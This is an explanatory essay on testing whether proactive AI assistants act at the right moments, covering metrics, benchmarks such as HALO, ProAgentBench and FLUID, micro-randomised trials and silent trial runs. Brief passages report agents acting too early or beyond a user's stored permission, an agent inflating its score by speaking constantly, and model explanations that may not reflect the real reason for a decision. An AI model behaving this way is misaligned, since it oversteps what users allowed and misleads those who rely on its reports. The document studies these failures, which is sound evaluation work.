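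The right rule depends on the action. The owner can reasonably decide whether a device whispers in their own ear. A veto seems the better default for pictures of guests, and a microphone in a shared bedroom should need everyone's agreement. The designer can often reduce conflict by changing the action. If only one person in the family wants to know that rain is coming, the speaker can message that person's phone instead of interrupting dinner.

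## Testing whether a device acts at the right times

Suppose the speaker messages one member of the family that rain is coming, and she takes an umbrella. The message looks like a success, but she might have looked out of the window and taken the umbrella anyway. The device was right to act only if acting was better for her at that moment than silence. Let $Y_1$ be how well things turn out for her if the device acts, counting the cost of the interruption, and $Y_0$ how well they turn out if it stays silent. A tester would like to know whether

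$$Y_1-Y_0>0.$$

You can't tell directly from a log whether a device acted at the right time, because the log doesn't record what would have happened if the device had chosen differently. Measuring how well the device predicts failure isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues cite research in which systems that predicted failure well still made results worse. Suppose an assistant watches 100 tasks, 20 of which would fail without help. It steps in on 30 tasks, including 18 of those 20. If it rescues 6 of the 18 but spoils 7 of the 12 that would have succeeded, 21 tasks fail instead of 20.

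Most tests therefore use a substitute. Somebody decides at which moments action was wanted, and the testers count how often the device agrees.

### What the measures count

Every common measure has a way to score well without good judgement.

| Measure | What it counts | How to score well without good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of wanted moments at which the device acts | Act at every moment |
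| Precision | Share of the device's actions that people want | Act only in the most obvious cases |
| False alarms per hour | Unwanted actions in an hour of use | Never act |
| Inaction | Share of all responses in which the device is wrongly silent | Never stay silent |
| Timing window | Share of events for which the device acts within an acceptable period | Repeat the message until one falls in the period |
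| Acceptability | Share of decisions that a judge approves | Stay silent, if most test moments call for silence |

Reporting precision and recall together helps, but F1, which combines them, is easy to misread because a device can score fairly well without making any decisions. If half the test moments call for action, a device that always acts has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 score of 67 per cent.

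False alarms per hour reflect an owner's experience better than a percentage does. A device that acts at 1 per cent of the moments when it shouldn't makes about 0.6 mistakes an hour if it checks once a minute, but 36 if it checks every second. When scoring with timing windows, Tang and colleagues recommend matching each event with at most one action, so that repeated messages lower the device's precision.

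The Brier score measures how good a device's probability estimates are. It is the average of $(\hat p-y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the estimate and $y$ is 1 if action was wanted and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. But when action is wanted at one moment in 100, a useless device that always answers 1 per cent scores 0.0099, which is nearly perfect.

### HALO: judging silence as well as action

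In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge whole decisions, including decisions to do nothing. The researchers created 50 fictional people, five in each of ten areas of life such as travel, health and work. Each person has email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet, a database and some text files. Each also has eight scenarios, for a total of 400. The scenarios are divided equally among four kinds of need: something missing for a future activity, an activity that has stalled, a possible loss, and an optional benefit.

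A scenario consists of four to six events, such as a new message or calendar entry. At a given moment, the agent sees the events so far and can search the files and database any number of times before taking one action or none. It starts afresh each time, so its earlier actions have no consequences.

The researchers tested ten models and sampled two moments per scenario for each, which gave 8,000 responses. Twenty annotators recorded how far the agent had gone, on a scale that matches the four depths of action, and then accepted or rejected the response. If they rejected an action, they also marked whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. The table shows six of the ten models, and each figure is a share of a model's 800 responses.

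| Model | Took no action | Carried something out | Too early | Too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 10% | 11% | 7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 15% | 11% | 8% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 4% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 30% | 28% | 19% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 27% | 25% | 20% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5% | 13% | 28% | 17% | 30.4% |

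Even at the best score, 72.88 per cent, annotators rejected more than a quarter of the responses. Of the 3,575 rejected responses from all ten models, 61.2 per cent came too early, went too far or did both. This share ranged from 44 to 80 per cent between models, and in four of them it didn't exceed half. Overall, acting too early was about three times as common as acting too late.

A single measure can mislead. For example, Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have, but only because it held back in just 3 of its 800 responses.

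Acting too readily can lower a model's acceptability score. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored 15 points lower. Its extra actions added 6 points, but it lost 21 by acting when annotators approved of silence. Acting more often doesn't always lower the score, since Qwen3.8-27B acted 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and scored 14 points higher.

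Annotators rejected some responses even though the timing was right. Among these, 53 per cent of the reminders gave too little help, while 76 per cent of the actions that agents carried out went too far. In one scenario, the user's stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had read the same restriction, added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. The annotator marked Claude's message as excessive.

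Annotators also accepted more reminders when the agent had found something in the files or database: 59 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when it hadn't. Some of that gap comes from differences between the models and between the moments. After adjusting for both, Pei and colleagues estimated the gap at 9 percentage points.

#### How far to trust the scores

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the 400 scenarios. Two people checked each one. At first both approved only 214, and the researchers sent 111 back for revision. The model's instructions required every scenario to include a point at which acting would be too early and another at which it would be too late. The 61.2 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how many such points the test contains, and Pei and colleagues don't present it as an estimate of how often agents act too early in daily life.

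Only one annotator judged each response in HALO, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. In PITCH, even members of the same group chat often disagreed about the best moment for a message. HALO's annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds and were judging on behalf of a fictional person. HALO's ranking of the models is more reliable than its scores, because the same annotator judged every model on a given scenario.

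The agents could notify the user but couldn't get a reply, so the test doesn't cover the decision to ask.

Replacing the annotators with software would make such tests much cheaper, but it didn't work here. Pei and colleagues trained a small model on 7,600 of the responses and checked it on the other 400, where it matched the annotator's verdict 56 per cent of the time. People accepted 55 per cent of all responses, so a judge that approved everything would have done about as well. The trained judge for ProactiveBench had agreed with people far more often, which suggests that a judge needs to be checked again for each test.

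### Real computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real work instead of invented scenarios. For a month, volunteers, mostly students, ran software that took a screenshot every second. The researchers collected over 500 hours of activity and divided it into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI tool. They treated turning to an AI tool as a sign that the person needed help at that moment. A model is given the previous five minutes of activity and has to distinguish these moments from similar ones when the person didn't use AI.

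Real requests come in bursts. If $\mu$ is the average gap between requests and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps, the burstiness $(\sigma-\mu)/(\sigma+\mu)$ is 0 for requests at random times and close to 1 for extreme clusters. The volunteers' requests had a burstiness of 0.79. When a language model chose from the same possible moments, the burstiness was 0.17, so data invented by a model would misrepresent when people want help.

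Measured by F1 score, the six untrained models showed almost no skill at timing. The published scores imply that about half the test moments were moments of need, so always acting would have scored 66.7 per cent. The models scored between 66 and 70 when simply asked. Two reached 71.3 when they reasoned step by step, but their other scores imply a slightly higher share of moments of need, and with that share always acting would have scored 71 or 72.

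The models show a little more skill when measured by accuracy. The best scored 64.4 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Training on 741 real examples raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 57 to 74 per cent, while training on as many synthetic ones raised it only to 62. All these models are old now, but the advantage of real data is large enough to take seriously.

The main weakness is the definition of need. Somebody who opens a chatbot wants help but might not have wanted the chatbot to speak first, and a person who is stuck but never thinks of asking is counted as not needing help. Tang and colleagues, three of whom worked on ProAgentBench, also note in their survey that opening an AI tool is only a proxy for need.

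### Physical tasks

In physical tasks, an observer can often see whether a step is finished. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people who made things such as badges and notebooks while following instructions from a headset. They had to tell the headset when they were ready for the next instruction. The researchers marked the periods when the parts were correctly in place, then replayed 1,179 steps to several models to find out when each model would have moved on without being told.

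The researchers measured how often the model would have moved on to the next step wrongly, usually because the person wasn't finished, and how much time it would have saved. For example, if a badge was ready 10 seconds before its maker asked for the next step, and the model would have moved on 1.5 seconds after the badge was ready, it would have saved 8.5 of the 10 seconds, or 85 per cent of the possible time.

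| Method | Moved on wrongly | Share of possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with video, checking every second | 47.9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 with images, checking every second | 20.4% | 32% |
| No AI: wait as long as an expert took | 39.6% | 36% |
| No AI: wait 10 seconds longer than the expert | 18.7% | 24% |

When the researchers scored every second separately, Gemini with video was the most accurate, at 83 per cent, but it would have moved on wrongly in almost half the steps. As in PITCH, the first "yes" is final, so small errors accumulate. Few of the methods clearly beat the simple timers. Andrist and colleagues reasonably decided against a live trial, because people would mostly have been reacting to the errors.

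#### Scoring timing by degree

Andrist and colleagues counted a prompt one second too early as just as wrong as one given 30 seconds too early. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, gave partial credit instead. They used 115 recorded sessions in which a human instructor watched through a learner's camera and talked the learner through a task. For each unrequested remark, they marked when the first signs appeared that it might be needed ($t_{\text{early}}$), when there was enough evidence that it was ($t_{\text{evid}}$), and when it stopped being useful ($t_{\text{latest}}$). A system that makes the same remark at time $t$ gets the score

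$$s(t)=\begin{cases}1-0.7\left(\dfrac{t_{\text{evid}}-t}{t_{\text{evid}}-t_{\text{early}}}\right)^2 & \text{if } t_{\text{early}}\le t<t_{\text{evid}}\\[10pt]\sqrt{\cos\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t-t_{\text{evid}}}{t_{\text{latest}}-t_{\text{evid}}}\right)} & \text{if } t_{\text{evid}}\le t<t_{\text{latest}}\end{cases}$$

and 0 at any other time. Suppose the first signs of a mistake appear at 10 seconds, the mistake is clear at 14, and a correction is useful until 24. A correction scores 0.83 at 12 seconds, 1 at 14, 0.84 at 19, 0.40 at 23 and nothing at 25.

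To check this approach, three researchers rated six possible times for each of 79 remarks. A simple version of the score, with a penalty that grew in a straight line, had a correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.65 for an all-or-nothing window. The curved version fitted the ratings better still, but Zhao and colleagues had adjusted it to these same ratings. The three researchers may also judge timing differently from learners.

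They then averaged the score over all the unrequested remarks that learners needed, counting missing remarks as 0. Their own agent scored 0.05 on one collection of recordings and 0.06 on the other, while the human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88. This comparison favours the instructors, because their remarks defined the windows. Still, timing was a large part of the problem. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 3.8 Live exactly when to speak, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.26.

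A version of their agent that simply asked a model whether to speak had timing scores of 0.12 and 0.17, over twice those of the full agent. It scored higher by making about 15 unrequested remarks a minute, over 60 per cent of which were repeats. It also talked during at least three-quarters of the learner's speaking time. Only 2 and 5 per cent of its unrequested remarks had the right content at an acceptable time, compared with 7 and 17 per cent for the full agent. Zhao and colleagues report this precision alongside the timing score, which makes it easy to see that the higher score came from speaking so often.

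The recordings also show why "speak when a step is finished" is a poor rule. When learners had the recipe and worked at their own pace, a remark was necessary at the end of a step only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they depended on the instructor.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The tests count different things, so these figures don't show that agents are good at handling email and very bad at teaching people to make coffee.

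| Test | One test case | What settles the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | A moment in an invented scenario | One annotator's verdict | 72.9% acceptable |
| ProAgentBench | A moment in a real log | Whether the person turned to an AI tool | 64.4% accuracy without training |
| Next-step study | One step of a physical task | Whether the parts were in place | 11% wrong, 32% of time saved |
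| FLUID | A necessary remark by an instructor | The content and window of that remark | 0.06 out of 1 |

The base rate alone can greatly change a score. A device with 80 per cent precision on a test in which half the moments call for action may have only 4 per cent precision in a home where one moment in 100 does.

PITCH fixes the message and tests only its timing. Oh and colleagues measured Jarvis's delay in turns of conversation and counted more than five as late, although a turn can last one second or thirty. Proactivity-Gym and KnowU-Bench use simulated users, whose preferences are known exactly because somebody wrote them.

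None of the four tests in the table measures $Y_1-Y_0$ for a real person, which is typical. Of the 13 tests and studies Tang and colleagues reviewed, three compared different policies, two measured short-term effects on people, and none followed the same people over the long term.

### Letting chance decide

Health researchers have a method that measures the effect of acting, at least on average. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the *micro-randomised trial* in 2015 for apps that send people prompts during the day. It works as follows:

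1. Researchers define the decision moments, such as five set times a day.
2. At each moment, the app checks whether a prompt would be safe and make sense. If the person is driving, it stays silent and the moment doesn't count.
3. Otherwise chance settles whether the app acts, with a known probability.
4. The app records an outcome soon afterwards, in the same way whether or not it acted.
5. The researchers compare the average outcome after a prompt with the average outcome after silence.

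*MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experiments for digital health, gives the example of an app for people who are trying to stop smoking. They report how strong their urge to smoke is, and the app then sends a prompt with a probability of one half. The outcome is whether they smoke in the next three hours. Researchers can also check how strong the urge is when the prompt helps most, which a designer needs to know to set a threshold for sending it.

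A coin toss doesn't depend on a person's mood or the weather, so over many moments the two groups of moments will be similar except for the prompt. $Y_1-Y_0$ is still unknown for any single moment, but the trial estimates its average. Each person contributes many moments of both kinds, so a small trial can produce a lot of data.

#### HeartSteps

One example is the six-week trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, which enrolled 44 adults. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, a random draw determined whether the app suggested some activity. The app sent nothing if its sensors showed that the user was already walking. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis, gives the number of participants as 37, probably because some people provided no usable data. With 37 people over 42 days, there were up to 7,770 decision moments.

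The outcome was the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to a baseline of 253, an increase of 14 per cent that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66 per cent, but the effect faded, so a one-week trial would have made the app look far more useful than it was. If the decline was steady, the effect was gone after about four weeks.

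Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average and 271 at the start. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect on step count, but step count may have been the wrong measure for these suggestions, because someone who stands up and stretches for a minute takes few steps.

*Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a plan for another trial, which will test directly for fading. The trial will randomly select one of three reminders at every mealtime, and the researchers will test whether the effect on meal logging changes during the study. Because all three options are reminders, the trial can show which one works best but not whether any of them works better than no reminder.

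#### Testing a rule nobody has tried

Records from a randomised trial can also be used to evaluate a new rule, such as "suggest a walk only after 5 pm". If the original probability was one half, researchers keep the moments at which chance happened to do what the new rule would have done, and count each one twice. The general formula, which Tang and colleagues give for cases where one action doesn't affect later ones, is

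$$\hat V=\frac{w_1R_1+w_2R_2+\dots+w_NR_N}{N},\qquad w_i=\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments and $R_i$ is the outcome of moment $i$. The original system had probability $p_i$ of doing what it did at that moment, and the new rule, given the same information, has probability $q_i$ of doing the same. In the example, the weight $w_i$ is 2 if the new rule would have made the same choice and 0 if not.

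The method needs some randomness in the original system. If a device always acts above its threshold and never below it, even a very long log won't show what would have happened if it had done the opposite. The method also becomes impractical if actions influence each other over time, because whole sequences of decisions must then match the new rule. With even odds at each of ten moments, only one sequence in 1,024 will match what the new rule would have done at all ten.

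### Assistants without an agreed outcome

There is no countable outcome, such as a number of steps, for testing a household assistant that might mention the rain, a cheaper television or an expiring passport. An considers this the main obstacle to progress because it also leaves developers with nothing sound to train a model on.

The obvious measures of whether a device acts at the right times don't work well. Time saved is relevant to a passport renewal but not to news about a friend. Counting how often people accept messages can reward attention-seeking ones. Asking people the next day whether a message was worth reading is better, but a micro-randomised trial needs an outcome that can be measured whether or not the device acts. Step counts meet that requirement, but ratings don't, because people can't rate a message they never received.

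One way round this is to show people the withheld messages a day later as well, and ask whether they would have wanted them at the time. They would be judging with hindsight, but the question would be the same in both groups. Another way is to run many narrow trials. A trial of laundry reminders could measure whether wet washing was left in the machine overnight, which a sensor can record in every case. But this wouldn't show whether a reminder is worth interrupting a quiet dinner for, and a general assistant has to make that kind of comparison all the time.

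An proposes a shared benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions. A machine-scored trial on 131.5 hours of labelled data showed that the benchmark's measures can distinguish between some reference policies. Owners would have to judge whether those measures match what they want.

### Silent trial runs

An owner can check one device in one home without waiting for an agreed outcome. In a *silent trial run*, the device senses and decides as usual but only records what it would have done, and the owner then reviews the record. Andrist and colleagues did something similar with a replay. They found that a model would have moved on wrongly in almost half the steps, and they learned this without confusing anyone in the middle of a task.

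Silent runs can expose frequent false alarms but are bad at ruling out rare ones. Suppose the device would have made 20 purchases in a month, and the owner approves of all of them. A device with a true error rate of 14 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of this result. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the owner would have to review about 300 purchases without finding a mistake. A silent run may therefore be enough testing for a device that controls lamps, but not for one that spends large sums.

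Misses are harder to find. If an owner wants action at one moment in 1,000 and reviews a random 100 of the moments when the device did nothing, they will probably find no misses, even if the device misses every one. A more practical method is for the owner to note each occasion when help would have been welcome, as it happens, and compare the notes with the device's record afterwards.

A silent run also can't show how people would react. An owner may approve of thirty suggestions when reviewing them separately and still find thirty a day unbearable. HALO has the same weakness, since every decision starts afresh. The main FLUID test has it too, because each system continues from what the human instructor actually said rather than from its own earlier remarks.

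Software such as AutoTap can check in advance whether automation rules respect a fixed limit the owner has stated, provided its model of the home is right. This kind of check cannot establish whether someone will want a suggestion.

### Logs and explanations

Once a device is in real use, a useful log has to include more than its actions. Tang and colleagues want it to record what the device could observe, which options and permissions it had, what it chose, how confident it was, and the probability with which it made that choice. The log should also record whether the person saw, accepted, rejected or undid the action, and what happened later. It should include the times when the device did not act, because recall can't be calculated without them.

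Such a log of family life would be very intrusive. The ProAgentBench team had software screen every screenshot for private information, let volunteers delete whatever they wanted, and then filtered the rest again. The researchers acknowledge that this may have removed some kinds of activity entirely. A household log would have a similar gap, probably in the situations where a badly timed remark does the most harm.

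An explanation of why the device acted could help its owner correct it. The Nest owners, who got no explanations, invented their own theories. This shows that people miss explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations would improve their corrections. Tang and colleagues recommend explanations but don't report testing whether they help. Oh and colleagues compared versions of Jarvis that hid and showed the source of its corrections, but the version with the source always came second, so its effect on the ratings can't be separated from the effect of order.

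An explanation may also be false, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Tang and colleagues therefore want the device to record its evidence, uncertainty and permission check when it makes the decision. The maker can test an explanation by replaying the moment with the stated reason removed. For example, an assistant might say that it suggested leaving early because of heavy traffic. If it still suggests leaving early when the roads in the replay are clear, the traffic wasn't the reason.
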